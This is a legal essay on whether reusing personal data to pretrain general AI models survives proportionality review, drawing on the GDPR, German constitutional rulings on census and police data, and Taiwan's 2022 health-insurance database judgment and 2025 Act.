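# Proportionality review of personal data reused to train general AI models

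## Reused data, model pretraining and the proportionality test

Constitutional courts, the EU's Court of Justice and many other courts use proportionality review to decide whether an interference with a fundamental right is lawful. In four steps, the court asks whether the interference has a legitimate aim, whether it helps to achieve that aim, whether a less intrusive means would achieve it equally well, and whether the gain is worth the harm. In privacy cases, judges have mostly applied the method to state measures such as wiretaps and police databases. In recent years, litigants and regulators have begun to apply it to developers who train general AI models on personal data collected for another purpose.

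Developers train a general model, also called a foundation model, without a fixed task, and people can later put it to many uses. The language models behind chatbots are familiar examples. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text, images or other data. European law defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so an unsigned post counts if someone could work out who wrote it. Repurposing means using personal data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for.

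Regulators have already taken up this dispute. Ruschemeier's *Generative AI and Data Protection* recounts that the Italian data protection authority opened a case against OpenAI that led to a temporary national ban on ChatGPT, and later found that the company had breached the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Polish regulators also opened an investigation, and several German regulators sent OpenAI lists of questions. Ruschemeier concludes that data protection authorities already act as AI regulators, whether or not they hold that title.

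### How a pretraining corpus is built

Developers rarely publish their full training sets, but EU law now requires providers of general models to publish a summary. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form for this summary. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must describe in it the public and private datasets they used, data scraped from the web, data from users, and synthetic data generated by other models.

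Most pretraining text usually comes from the open web. A crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, saves a copy of whatever it reaches. The developer then filters out spam and broken pages, removes many of the duplicates and cuts the remaining text into short pieces called tokens. During pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next token. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. It repeats this over the whole corpus. No step requires anyone to know who wrote a page or whom it describes.

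A web crawl collects a lot of information about people, including staff pages, obituaries, a local paper's court reports and a forum thread about somebody's divorce. Ruschemeier points out that at this scale nobody can review the data by hand, and that separating personal from non-personal data becomes difficult or impossible. But data protection rules are written on the assumption that a controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process data) can identify the data it holds and what it does with them.

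Other sources of data are easier to trace to individuals. A social network company already holds its members' posts, with account names attached, and a chatbot provider holds its users' conversations. Developers also license archives from publishers and other companies, and public bodies sometimes release or share official records such as judgments, registers and medical files.

Almost none of the data used for pretraining was created to train a model. People wrote forum posts for other members of the forum. Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in *Purpose Limitation and Machine Learning under the GDPR*, observe that sellers rarely gather transaction histories or loyalty-card data with the explicit purpose of training models. Their example is an address that a customer supplied for a delivery and that the seller later uses to train a product recommendation system. The exceptions are text that a developer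 pays people to write and, arguably, new chats with a service that announces at the outset that it will train on them.

What happens after training also affects how serious the interference is. Language models memorise some of their training examples, which has allowed researchers to extract personal information from them. According to Ruschemeier, larger models memorise more, and memorisation is strongest for text that appears several times in the corpus.

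### The four steps, run once

An example that doesn't involve AI shows how the steps work. The law firm Morgan Lewis' guide *When is it permissible to use data beyond its original purpose* discusses using vehicle registration data to warn car owners of a safety recall. A manufacturer has found a dangerous fault. Its sales records list the cars' original buyers, while the official register lists the current owners, who gave their details because the law required it.

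Preventing accidents is a legitimate aim. A measure is suitable if it helps achieve its aim, even if it does not work every time. Writing to the present owner meets this test because it makes a repair more likely.

The third step, necessity, asks whether a less intrusive means would serve the aim equally well. Using the old sales records would keep the register closed, but cars change hands and many letters would go to the wrong house, so that alternative does not defeat the measure. The registration office could instead post the letters itself, and the manufacturer would never see an address. If the office can do this without much trouble, handing over the register is not necessary and fails the test, however good the aim.

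The last step is to weigh the gain against the harm. Here the harm is receiving one letter, and the recipient is also the person whose brakes may fail. Morgan Lewis, working from the GDPR's rules on reuse, favours the warning for similar reasons. The warning serves the owners' interests, and they could arguably have foreseen it.

Suppose the manufacturer wants the same addresses to advertise a new model. The aim is still lawful and the letters would still help, but the firm has other ways to advertise, and the owners get nothing in return for losing control of details they could not withhold. The assessment depends a good deal on the wording of the aim. The firm could hardly "reach the present owners of this car" without the register, but it has many other ways to "sell cars". Pretraining raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, because a developer may describe the aim as building a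 capable general model, and almost any data help a little with that.

### Purpose limitation and the GDPR's rules

Purpose limitation is the rule that organisations collect personal data for specified purposes and do not reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes. The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), from the body that then advised the EU on data protection, divides the rule into purpose specification and compatible use, and leaves compatibility to a case-by-case assessment. European law has never banned all reuse. However, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires that data be processed for specified purposes, so a dispute about reuse can become a constitutional one.

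Five provisions of the GDPR, which the Official Journal of the European Union (2016) printed in full, recur in the arguments about training.

Article 5(1)(b) sets out purpose limitation but treats reuse for scientific research or statistics as compatible in principle, subject to safeguards. Under the regulation's preamble, "scientific research" is broad enough to include privately funded work and technological development. The preamble is stricter about statistics, requiring that the result be aggregate data and not be used to support decisions about a particular person.

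The legitimate-interest test in Article 6(1)(f) allows processing without consent if the processing is necessary for a legitimate interest and people's rights and interests do not override that interest. It requires particular care when the data is about a child. Public authorities cannot rely on it when they carry out their tasks.

Under Article 6(4), a controller that reuses data for a new purpose must assess whether that purpose is compatible with the original one, unless the new use rests on consent or on a necessary and proportionate law. The controller must consider the link between the purposes, the context of collection, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for people and the safeguards. Funta and Kohlenz read the provision as a limited allowance for changing purposes and warn against using it to avoid purpose limitation.

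Article 9 prohibits processing special-category data, such as data on health, religion, politics and sexuality, unless a listed exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and data that the person has "manifestly made public", but not a company's legitimate interest.

Article 21 gives people a right to object to processing under Article 6(1)(f). In practice, developers offer this right as an opt-out. The right is limited because the person must give grounds relating to their own situation, and the controller may continue if it demonstrates compelling reasons. An objection is guaranteed to succeed only against direct marketing.

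When a platform trains on its own members' posts, it changes the purpose of data it already holds, so Article 6(4) is the natural starting point. A different company that scrapes the same posts can argue that this is its first collection of the data and that training was the declared purpose from the start, even though the people who wrote the posts would notice no difference.

The rules may soon change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, and the member states' governments announced their position on it in the Council of the EU's press release of 21 October 2026, *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the governments' text would let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, with a right to object. The privacy group noyb calls this "digital expropriation".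 Its *AI* (2026) argues that the draft article would presume that the companies' interest prevails, and that the right to object, which the governments cite as a safeguard, would apply anyway. The governments rejected one of the Commission's larger changes and kept the existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament settles its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Until the institutions agree, the five provisions apply as they stand.

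### Two kinds of proportionality

Lawyers use "proportionality" for two different exercises, and arguments about AI training often switch between them. In the first, a constitutional court decides whether the legislature was entitled to pass a statute authorising an interference with everybody's rights. In the second, a civil court or a regulator weighs a single company's interests in using data against the interests of the people concerned, usually under Article 6(1)(f).

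| Step | Constitutional court, reviewing a statute | Civil court or regulator, weighing a company's use |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | A public aim, such as road safety | Any lawful interest, including a commercial one |
| Suitability | The statute helps to reach the aim | Seldom a separate step; usually part of necessity |
| Necessity | No milder law would work equally well | No less intrusive processing would serve the interest equally well |
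| Balance | Public gain against the burden on all whom the law affects | The company's interest against the rights of the people in the data |
| Outcome | The statute stands, falls or needs amendment | The company may or may not continue this use |

A company has fundamental rights of its own, including the freedom to conduct a business, and these are weighed against the rights of the people whose data it reuses. A state has no such rights and must justify its actions by the public good it pursues. A ruling that strikes down a police statute therefore does not settle what a software company may do, though it may help a great deal in judging how serious a given reuse of data is.

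The GDPR contains both exercises. Article 6(1)(f) calls for the company version. Article 6(3), which covers processing under a legal duty or for a public task, calls for the constitutional version by requiring a law that is "proportionate to the legitimate aim pursued". The EDPB's *What are the basic processing principles under the GDPR?*, a plain-language guide from the board of EU data protection regulators, adds to the confusion by telling every organisation to process only data that are "necessary and proportionate" to its purpose. That standard applies even to a bakery with a customer list, without a court being involved.

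### Two examples and five positions

Two cases of repurposing show where the positions on training diverge.

Example (a) concerns records that people had to give a public body. Everyone in a country must belong to a public health insurer, which pays for a doctor's visit only if the diagnosis goes on file. Years later the insurer de-identifies the files by removing names and other direct identifiers, so patients are less likely to be recognised, though they still could be. It then passes the files to a developer to pretrain a general model. *Compatibility test*, a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a legal report in which the Spanish data protection agency pointed out that people can neither consent nor object when their data is processed under a legal obligation, so using it later for a different purpose may be problematic. As a public authority acting in its tasks, the insurer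 cannot rely on its legitimate interests. It will normally need a statute, which a court would then review.

In example (b), a woman has posted publicly on a social network for fifteen years about her holidays and her politics, and once about her brother's illness. The company announces that it will pretrain a general model on public posts and provides a form for objections. It relies on Article 6(1)(f), so the company version of the test applies. She chose to publish her posts, and for her political opinions the company can point to the exception for data manifestly made public. Her brother made no such choice and may not even have an account. The complaint by noyb about the draft law is partly on behalf of people like him, who were never customers.

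There are five competing positions on such cases. The strictest test, known as hypothetical re-collection, comes from German constitutional rulings on police and intelligence data. It permits a new use only if the law would allow someone to collect the data afresh for that use by comparably intrusive means. A more permissive view accepts reuse without consent as long as people can opt out and an independent body supervises what happens to the data. A third group would let nobody reuse data in bulk until a law has set the purposes and limits. A fourth accepts reuse only with consent, because they think a company's wish to train a model cannot override a person's say over their own data. A Cologne court adopted the fifth position in a 2025 case about Meta: training on public posts passes the balancing test if the company takes adequate precautions.

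## The view that a new use must be justified as if the data were collected again

The strictest of the five positions developed over four decades in German constitutional court cases about a census and police files. None of those cases involved a general AI model. People who apply them to pretraining argue that putting personal data to a new use interferes with people's rights a second time, and so needs a reason strong enough to have justified collecting the data for that use.

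### From the census to hypothetical re-collection

A German law of 1982 required residents to answer census questions about their home, job, religion and journey to work or face a fine. It also let municipalities correct their population registers with the answers, and let statistical offices pass answers, without the names, to ministries and other bodies. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled on complaints against this law in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983). The judges derived a right to "informational self-determination" from the constitution's protection of personality and human dignity. Under this right, people in principle decide for themselves who may learn and use their personal data. The judges reasoned that people who cannot tell what others know about them become cautious, and that someone who expects the authorities to record who attends a demonstration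 may stay at home.

The state may restrict this right for an overriding public interest, through a clear and proportionate statute. In assessing how serious a restriction is, the judges considered more than whether a detail is intimate. A trivial detail can gain meaning once someone links it to others, so they held that no data is insignificant under automatic processing. The harm depends on what the holder may do with the data, and a court cannot assess that without knowing the purpose. A legislature that compels people to hand over data must therefore specify the purposes precisely, and the state may not stockpile identifiable data for purposes it has yet to define.

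The judges upheld the census questions, on condition that the legislature added safeguards, but struck down the register comparison and the transfers to ministries and municipalities. They rejected these transfers even without names, because a recipient could work out whom an entry described without much difficulty. They allowed transfers for scientific purposes because the data went only to officials or people of equivalent status, without names or addresses, and because they thought scientists generally take no interest in the individual.

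For years afterwards the court asked whether a new use was "incompatible" with the original purpose, which is close to the test controllers still apply under Article 6(4) GDPR. The court had adopted a more exact test by 2016, when it reviewed the surveillance powers of the Federal Criminal Police Office, the national police agency (Federal Constitutional Court, 2016). If the same authority keeps using data for the same task and to protect the same interests, it needs no new grounds, even to follow up a chance lead. Any other use is a change of purpose and a separate interference. If the data came from intrusive surveillance, a court then applies the test of hypothetical re-collection, asking whether the constitution would allow the state to collect them again for the new purpose by comparably intrusive means.

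Suppose police tap a phone to prevent a bombing and overhear talk of a stolen bicycle. They would not have been allowed to tap the phone to find a bicycle, so they may not use the recording to look for it. If they overhear plans for a kidnapping, they may use the recording, because a threat to someone's life and liberty is comparably serious to a bombing.

The court does not apply the test rigidly. The police need less evidence for the second use than for the original tap, and a recording that gives them a specific basis for further investigation is generally enough. An authority may also receive data that it has no power to collect itself. However, the new purpose must always match the old one in weight. The court does not relax the test for data from bugged homes and covert searches of devices. Each new use of such data needs an acute or at least a sufficiently identifiable danger, just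 as the original collection did. The court struck down several of the agency's powers to reuse and share data under these standards, including one that allowed reuse to protect witnesses and referred only to the agency's tasks in general.

### When the analysis is an interference of its own

Hypothetical re-collection concerns how the state originally obtained the data. In the next cases, the court also considered what the police could learn by combining the data.

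In 2017 the state of Hesse bought Gotham, a data analysis platform from the US company Palantir, and its police ran it under the name hessenDATA. It drew automatically on three police databases, and officers could add other sources, such as the contents of seized phones. About 2,100 people had access, and they used it in some 14,000 cases a year. One of the databases held routine police records, including accident reports and complaints, so it contained data on many witnesses and people who had merely been in a car crash. Hamburg passed a law almost identical to Hesse's but had not yet used it.

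In *Automated data analysis* (2023), which deals with both laws, the judges of the Federal Constitutional Court observed that purpose limitation dates from a time when officers read and compared files themselves, so their working hours limited what they could discover. Software removes that limit. By linking files, it can produce information that no single file contained, sometimes approaching a full profile of a person, and an algorithm may fill the gaps with guesses based on correlations. The judges concluded that automated analysis can burden people more than the original collection did. When it does, it is a separate interference that needs its own justification, in addition to the rules on changing purpose.

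A more serious interference needs a stronger justification. The court judged seriousness mainly by the kind and amount of data and the method of analysis.

| What the court considered | Less serious | More serious |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | The authority's own records | Many sources, including social networks and foreign agencies |
| People in the data | Suspects and their close contacts | Witnesses, victims and others who gave no cause |
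| How data enter the system | An officer adds each file by hand | The system imports whole databases or connects to the internet |
| Method | A search for a known name | An open search for statistical patterns |
| Result | A list of dangerous places | A machine's assessment of particular people |
| Scope for checking | A few fixed, simple steps | Complex steps that people cannot easily follow |

Self-learning systems, the court's term for AI, can be especially intrusive. As they learn, they can move away from what their programmers wrote, and it becomes hard to check how they reached a result. Software from private or foreign suppliers adds the risk that outsiders manipulate the data or access them unnoticed. The police may use such systems only with special procedural safeguards. A legislature that wants to allow analysis before there is any identifiable danger must limit the data and methods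 by law and expressly exclude self-learning systems.

Both laws passed the first three steps of the proportionality test. The judges accepted that preventing serious crime is a legitimate aim, that the analysis helps, and that no milder method works as well. The laws failed the final balancing step because they allowed the police to analyse almost unlimited data by almost any method to prevent crimes, without requiring an identifiable danger to something as weighty as life or liberty. The court declared Hamburg's provision void and left Hesse's in force under tighter conditions until the end of September 2023 at the latest. The powers to analyse data when a danger already exists remained in force because nobody had admissibly challenged them.

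A year later, the Federal Constitutional Court turned to storage in *Federal Criminal Police Office Act II* (2024). The case concerns, among other powers, a shared police database that held names, addresses and similar details of people whom the authorities had merely charged with an offence. The judges held that keeping such data in case they prove useful is itself a change of purpose, so the law must state what the data are kept for, set a threshold for storing them and limit how long the police may keep them. For crime prevention, the threshold is a forecast, based on facts, that the person is likely to be connected with future offences and that these particular data will help. A charge alone does not support such a forecast, and any forecast weakens with time. The judges also ruled out storing data in an open pool for uses to be decided later. They gave the legislature until the end of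 July 2025 to replace the provisions.

### The case for applying the rulings to training

A 2025 bill in Berlin would have let the police and fire service reuse personal data to train and test AI systems for their work. Botta judged this clause disproportionate in *Gesetz zur Reform des Berliner Polizei- und Ordnungsrechts*, an expert opinion for the Berlin parliament. The clause let the police skip anonymisation whenever it took too much effort and pass the data to outside firms without adequate safeguards. It did not exclude sensitive data, and it extended to AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk. Berlin's data protection commissioner (BlnBDI) pointed out in *Stellungnahme der Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit zum Gesetzentwurf zur Reform* (2025) that the bill would let the police train AI on body-camera footage beyond its normal storage period, and that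 personal data are hard to remove from a model afterwards.

Similar plans exist elsewhere in Germany. A bill in Baden-Württemberg's state parliament was meant to let the police develop and train their own software, partly to make them less dependent on foreign products. The civil-rights group GFF (2026) objected that a draft security package would allow police data to be transferred to private companies for AI training.

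These plans all concern tools for the authorities. Supporters who extend the argument to general models start from the premise that training is a new use of the data. Konstantinos Tsakiliotis argues that doubts under Article 6(1)(f) should be resolved in favour of informational self-determination, and he describes every phase of an AI project, from scraping to testing, as a separate act of processing personal data. Under the German approach, each phase would need its own justification.

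Most of the court's aggravating factors are also present. A web crawl takes in huge amounts of data from many sources, and nearly everyone in it gave no cause for being included. The training software looks for statistical patterns without any search term, and the result is a self-learning system whose workings even its developers struggle to explain. The court also judged the police laws by the most they allowed, not by what officers actually did with them or what current technology could do. Hamburg's legislators had replaced the word "analysis" with "interpretation" to signal that they did not want self-learning algorithms, but the judges found that this changed nothing. By the same reasoning, a developer's present intentions would count for little, and a court would have to consider all the many things that the rules permit people to do with a general model.

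At the hearing on the Hesse law, the state's interior ministry argued that one could never rule out that a given record would help prevent a serious crime, and it treated the whole platform as suitable for every case. The judges objected that data which cannot serve the purpose of a specific analysis must be left out unless there is a separate and sound reason to include them. A developer who says that almost any text helps a model a little is making the same argument as the ministry. That argument did not persuade the court even when the purpose was to prevent serious crime, which is a stronger reason for using the data than building a chatbot.

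Sorting the data is another difficulty. The court required the police to label or separate data from serious intrusions before an analysis. At the hearing everyone agreed that the police were not labelling their data. A crawled corpus has no such labels either, and after training it is too late to add them. Personal data that a model has memorised stay in it for as long as anyone keeps the model, with no deletion date. Supporters of this view can fairly compare such a model to the open pool that the court rejected in 2024.

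### What changes when nobody is the target

The main objection is that the rulings concern the state's power over individuals. In 2023, the judges were most troubled that software might link an innocent person to a crime and lead police to their door. They treated an analysis as less serious when it looks for dangerous places instead of people. They also gave some weight to the fact that a comparison takes seconds and leads to nothing if there is no match. Pretraining does not identify suspects, so writing an obituary that slightly changes a model's parameters does not lead to a police visit.

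Defenders of pretraining can find a better precedent in the census judgment. The judges insisted on precise purposes but made an exception for statistics, because nobody can know in advance all the questions that statistics will help to answer. The state may therefore collect statistical data for many purposes and keep them for later ones. Pretraining looks rather similar, since the developer wants regularities in language and facts about the world, does not care who wrote a particular sentence, and cannot list the later uses.

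But the judges attached strict conditions to the exception. Statistical offices must keep individual answers confidential, delete names and addresses as soon as possible, and anonymise the rest early. They may not pass the answers to other authorities in a form that identifies people, which is why the register comparison failed. The exception also covers only statistics that serve public functions. Developers who train on a web crawl meet few of these conditions. Names stay in the text because a model needs many of them to provide information about the world, and researchers have extracted personal information from trained models. A developer could rely on the comparison with statistics only by showing that the model can reveal almost nothing about identifiable people. This depends on evidence about memorisation, and the German court has never ruled on it.

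The court developed the re-collection test for data from intrusive surveillance, such as wiretaps. The statute on the Federal Criminal Police Office extends the test to all the agency's data, however obtained, but that was the legislature's choice for one agency. The test also requires a scale for comparing purposes. Police law grades dangers, suspicions and offences in detail, so a judge can decide whether a kidnapping is as grave as the bombing that justified the wiretap. There is no similar scale for ranking a purpose such as building "a capable general model". The rulings also bind the state, and whether they apply to private companies at all is disputed.

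Botta's opinion suggests that the argument has limits even against the police. Botta applied the court's 2023 standards in detail to the Berlin bill's clause on data analysis, but assessed the training clause under the EU directive on police data, which permits a change of purpose if the law provides for it and it is necessary and proportionate. Botta, who knows these rulings well, found the training clause unlawful as drafted but did not conclude that the police may never train on such data. Botta proposed amendments, including a ban on re-identifying people and a rule that outside firms may handle the data only on the authorities' behalf.

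### The insurer's files and the public posts

The patients whose files the insurer passes on in example (a) were never under surveillance, so the re-collection test does not apply in its strict form. But they had to hand over their diagnoses, and the census judgment requires the legislature to protect compelled data against other uses. The files also go to a different body for a different task, which is a change of purpose on any reading.

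So the question is whether a legislature could order everyone with health insurance to send their diagnoses to a company that wants to train a general model. A court would be very unlikely to accept that. The data are among the most sensitive, they cover almost the whole population, and paying for treatment is a more important purpose than improving a product with no fixed use. Removing names would not change the answer, since the judges in the census case rejected transfers of nameless records that were easy to trace back to people. A diagnosis combined with an age and a series of treatment dates may be just as easy to trace.

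A developer could reply that files from volunteers would give a distorted picture of illness. The judges accepted a similar argument in 1983, when they allowed a compulsory count of the whole population because voluntary surveys had too many sources of error, although they told the legislature to check from time to time whether better methods had become available. This reply supports a narrower law, similar to the research transfers that the judges allowed in 1983. Such a law might let researchers bound by official secrecy train a medical model on records without names or addresses, and forbid any other use. A law that permitted transfers "for the development of AI" would probably fail, because a court would judge it by the widest use its wording allows.

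Example (b) turns out differently because no one spied on the woman or compelled her to write her posts, so a court that asks whether comparably intrusive means would be lawful today has little to compare. The social network company could collect similar posts tomorrow by announcing the purpose in advance, and a competitor could try to scrape the old ones. Whether either may do so depends on Article 6(1)(f), the provision already in dispute. The re-collection test can't settle the case, because it relies on the rules on collection, and people disagree about how those rules apply to training by private companies.

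Treating analysis as a separate interference is more useful. Her holiday photos, her politics and her brother's illness reveal more together than apart, and the public status of each post does not settle how serious it is to combine them. The training software does not compile a file on her, and if the model cannot reproduce or connect what she wrote, the added burden is small. But if a stranger can ask the finished model about her and get an accurate summary, the company has built something much closer to the profiles that worried the judges in 2023. Promising not to use the model that way would not help the company much unless the promise was binding and the company could enforce it against everyone who uses the model.

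Her brother, who published nothing, has the strongest claim under these rulings. The court repeatedly gave extra weight to people who had done nothing to prompt the use of their data, and the company cannot defend itself against his claim by pointing out that his sister chose to post.

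## The view that reuse is allowed if people can opt out and an independent body supervises

The insurer's files in example (a) closely resemble a real database in Taiwan, and a 2022 ruling on that database is the main support for the second position. The German court asks whether the state could lawfully collect the data again, whereas Taiwan's judges asked whether research was important enough to justify reuse without consent, and then what control people should keep over data already collected from them.

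### A database that everyone has to join

Taiwan introduced National Health Insurance in 1995 and requires everyone who qualifies to enrol. To get paid, hospitals and clinics send diagnoses, prescriptions and treatment records to the National Health Insurance Administration, which runs the scheme. From 2000 a research institute offered these data to outside researchers on the agency's behalf, and the agency later took over. It also sends a copy to a health ministry data centre that holds other records, such as those of births, deaths and disabilities.

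In 2012 seven people wrote to the agency to refuse any use of their records outside the insurance scheme. Three civic groups, including the Taiwan Association for Human Rights, had organised the letters (*Constitutional Court Rules on National Health Insurance Case*, 2022). The agency turned them down, arguing that the research improved public health and that it managed the data strictly. The seven sued, lost, and petitioned the constitutional judges in 2017. They never disputed that the agency may use their records to run the insurance.

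The Constitutional Court (憲法法庭) decided the case on 12 August 2022 in *111年憲判字第13號判決*, known in English as Judgment 111-Hsien-Pan-13. The fifteen justices voted separately on each point.

| Question | Result | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Is the research exception in the data protection law clear enough? | Yes | 14–1 |
| Is the exception proportionate? | Yes | 10–5 |
| May the law do without an independent supervisor? | Warning that this may be unconstitutional; three years to act | 9–6 |
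| May the agency share the database without a detailed statute? | No; three years to act | 15–0 |
| May the law leave people no way to stop the reuse? | No; three years to act | 12–3 |

### Why research without consent passed

Taiwan's Personal Data Protection Act prohibits the use of medical, genetic and similar data unless an exception applies. The exception in this case covers public agencies and academic research institutions that need the data for statistics or academic research on medicine or health. Either the provider must process the data or the researcher must publish the results in a way that prevents anyone from recognising a particular person.

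The justices first held that processed records remain personal data as long as some method, however difficult, could lead back to the individual. Only data that nobody could ever trace would fall outside the constitutional right. The justices called it a scientific fact that health records differ so much between people that someone using extreme means could always trace them. Their test is stricter than the one in the GDPR's preamble, which considers the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

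The justices then chose how strictly to review the exception. In 2005 Taiwan's constitutional judges had applied an intermediate standard to a plan to fingerprint the population. A government body argued that the health database deserved no stricter review because nobody used it to identify people. The justices disagreed because health records reveal far more than a fingerprint. A patient's age and choice of clinic suggest where they live and travel, and the records may show a workplace injury, domestic violence or a family disease. Someone could use them to predict a person's health and character, which could affect their job and insurance. The state therefore needed a particularly important public interest and the least intrusive means of serving it.

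The exception still passed all four steps:

- **Aim.** The constitution tells the state to promote health and medical research, and research findings benefit everyone. The justices added that an independent body should examine each application strictly.
- **Suitability.** Using existing records makes studies cheaper and some of them possible at all.
- **Necessity.** Fully anonymous data would be less intrusive, but researchers could no longer compare variables and find connections between them. The justices also relied on the limits built into the exception, which admits only certain users and purposes and requires de-identification.
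- **Balance.** Privacy in health data is a weighty interest, but so is treating and preventing disease. The justices found the exception proportionate "in principle".

### Control before use and control afterwards

The justices then asked what remains of the right once the state may lawfully use someone's data without consent. They distinguished control before use, which is the power to give or refuse consent, from control afterwards, which applies during and after use and includes the power to have data deleted or to stop or restrict their use. The research exception removes the first, but in the justices' view a person keeps the second whether or not they consented.

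Existing law let people demand a stop to the use of their data only if the data were disputed, the purpose had lapsed or the use was illegal. The seven claimants had no remedy because their records were accurate and the agency was using them lawfully. The justices accepted that the law could limit opting out, but objected that the legislature had refused everyone without weighing the privacy interest against the particular use. A new law had to specify who may demand a stop, on what grounds and by what procedure, and when the state may refuse. If the legislature missed the three-year deadline, people could demand a stop directly.

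The insurance statute regulated how the agency collects data but left their use to the general data protection law, which contains nothing specific about a national health database. The only specific rules were administrative ones made by the agency and the ministry. All fifteen justices held that a statute must specify who may store, transfer and use the data, for what purposes, under what conditions and with what safeguards.

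The majority called independent supervision a key safeguard because patients cannot track their data once it leaves their control. The supervisor should check whether data users obey the law, whether each study serves a sufficiently important interest, and whether it needs compulsory data. The justices left the legislature free to create one general regulator or specialised bodies.

### Objections from inside and outside the court

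The court's official print, *111年憲判字第13號* (2022), includes six separate opinions. Huang Jau-yuan, joined by four colleagues, wrote the main dissent on proportionality. Huang doubted that all medical research serves a particularly important interest, since the category includes students' theses and studies that companies commission. Yang Hui-chin, who joined the dissent, gave the example of research on removing age spots. The majority had left this problem to a future supervisor without giving it any criteria.

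Huang's second objection was to the agency's de-identification, which in practice deleted only names and addresses and replaced identity numbers and similar entries with codes that someone could link to other databases. United States health privacy rules list eighteen kinds of identifier to remove before data stop being protected, with a narrower set of exceptions for research. The agency also offered researchers only two sizes of file, a sample of two million people or the whole population, whatever the study needed. Hsieh Ming-yan pointed out that the wording of the exception lets either the provider or the researcher de-identify the data, so a provider could hand over fully identifiable records as long as the researcher published none of them.

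These objections are persuasive on necessity, because the majority's reasoning that researchers need detailed data does not explain why they need every detail for every study. Huang conceded that the claimants had not shown the database had ever caused widespread or serious harm, and that researchers working with statistics rarely have a reason to look for individuals. Huang saw the opt-out as a way to deal with uncertainty about the risk. If the risk is as small as the agency claims, few people will opt out and research will lose little, but if it is larger, people can protect themselves.

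The health ministry argued that opt-outs would distort the samples. Huang answered that a sample of two million is already imperfect, that the ministry had produced no evidence of serious distortion, and that in England only about 5.4 per cent had opted out. The legislature could also make exceptions for studies that needed everyone's data.

Three justices rejected the opt-out holding, although they did not oppose the right to opt out itself. Tsai Tzung-jen, who wrote for them, argued that the constitution already gives people the power to stop the use of their data, so the lack of a statute cannot take it away. Tsai also questioned the distinction between refusing before and after data are used, reasoning that data are used repeatedly and consent matters each time, so a refusal after one use still comes before the next.

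Five of the six dissenters on supervision wanted a stronger ruling. One of them, Hsu Tzong-li, thought de-identification could count as the least intrusive means only if an independent supervisor was already in place, and compared the majority's approach to letting the state board first and buy a ticket later. The sixth, Wu Chen-huan, objected to the demand for an independent supervisor, arguing that nobody had asked the court for it and that the constitution does not require such a body.

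Chang Chen-Hung (張陳弘, 2024), in *111年憲判字第13號判決評析*, criticised how the justices separated the two statutes. They reviewed the data protection exception as a general rule and found it proportionate, then struck down the insurance rules for lack of detail. They never examined whether the agency's actual reuse of the database under that exception was proportionate, and so, in Chang's view, gave the legislature almost no guidance on how to design a lawful system. Justice Huang made a similar point. The data protection law has no opt-out either, so Huang found it odd to call its exception proportionate and then hold that the missing opt-out violates the constitution.

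### From the missed deadline to the 2025 Act

The cabinet approved a draft law in May 2025, which the premier presented as a way to protect privacy while keeping up with AI and big data (Taipei Times, 2025). The legislature did not finish work on it by the August deadline, so the National Health Insurance Administration (健保署) issued interim guidelines and let people opt out at its offices or through its app (Taipei Times, 2025). The guidelines, *全民健康保險資料研究利用與停止利用申請作業及管理要點*, required that reuse advance medical research and that applicants get approval from an ethics committee.

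The legislature passed the National Health Insurance Data Management Act on 2 December 2025, and it took effect on 10 August 2026. The Act bars commercial use and allows only government agencies, domestic medical institutions, universities and academic bodies that the government commissions to use the data, according to the broadcaster 東森美洲電視 in *健保新法上路！違規最高罰1千萬 一情況恐關10年* (2026). Users receive only pseudonymised data, with codes replacing identities. If a study yields industrial profits within fifteen years, a share of them goes to the insurance fund. Anyone who uses the data without approval risks a fine of up to NT$10 million, about US$318,000.

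The justices approved reuse for medicine and health, but Article 1 of the English text of the *National Health Insurance Data Management Act* (Ministry of Health and Welfare, 2025) also names social welfare, academic research and the statutory duties of government agencies. A study with no link to health could not rely on the majority's reasoning about proportionality.

On supervision, the promulgated Chinese text, 總統府's *全民健康保險資料管理條例* (2025), has an advisory council review safeguards and handle disputes over applications and opt-outs. At least three quarters of the council's members must be experts, representatives of human rights and patient groups, or respected public figures. But the health ministry, which is responsible for the agency that holds the data, appoints the members. The justices left the design of supervision open, so the council may satisfy them, though it falls short of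 the outside supervisor that Hsu and Hsieh had in mind.

Two separate thirty-day periods have caused some confusion. The agency has thirty days to process each opt-out. The second period is the thirty days after the Act takes effect, when the ministry and the agency must stop processing requests for data, the Taipei Times reported. People can opt out in that time, and the Act treats those who do nothing as having consented. That period would have ended in early September 2026, but the agency's guide, 健保署's *全民健康保險資料管理條例 QA* (2025), confirms that people may opt out at any time and later change their minds. Government agencies may override an opt-out only where a law expressly allows it or an imminent danger makes it necessary.

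Y. Tony Yang, a professor at George Washington University, argued in the Taipei Times that the Act "treats inertia as authorization". Many people know little about how the state uses health data, so requiring them to find and complete an opt-out procedure turns a constitutional right into an administrative hurdle. Yang would have preferred to let people opt in to particular research and help set its priorities.

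The criticism is right that someone who has never heard of the database has not consented to anything. However, the judgment does not depend on presumed consent, because the majority allowed the research without any consent. Silence under the Act means only that a person has not used their control afterwards. How much that control is worth depends on whether people know about it. Huang considered asking everyone before each study, but expected most people to press "agree" blindly. At a minimum, Huang wrote, people should be able to find out who has used their data and then decide whether to stop it.

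### What changes with pretraining

Supporters of this view rely on two conditions in the judgment, an opt-out and independent supervision. But the majority reached those conditions only after it had accepted the purpose of the reuse and who could reuse the data. It upheld the exception because the exception was limited to health research by public and academic bodies. A company that pretrains a general model and sells access to it falls outside those limits, and offering an opt-out does not make its reuse serve the public interest.

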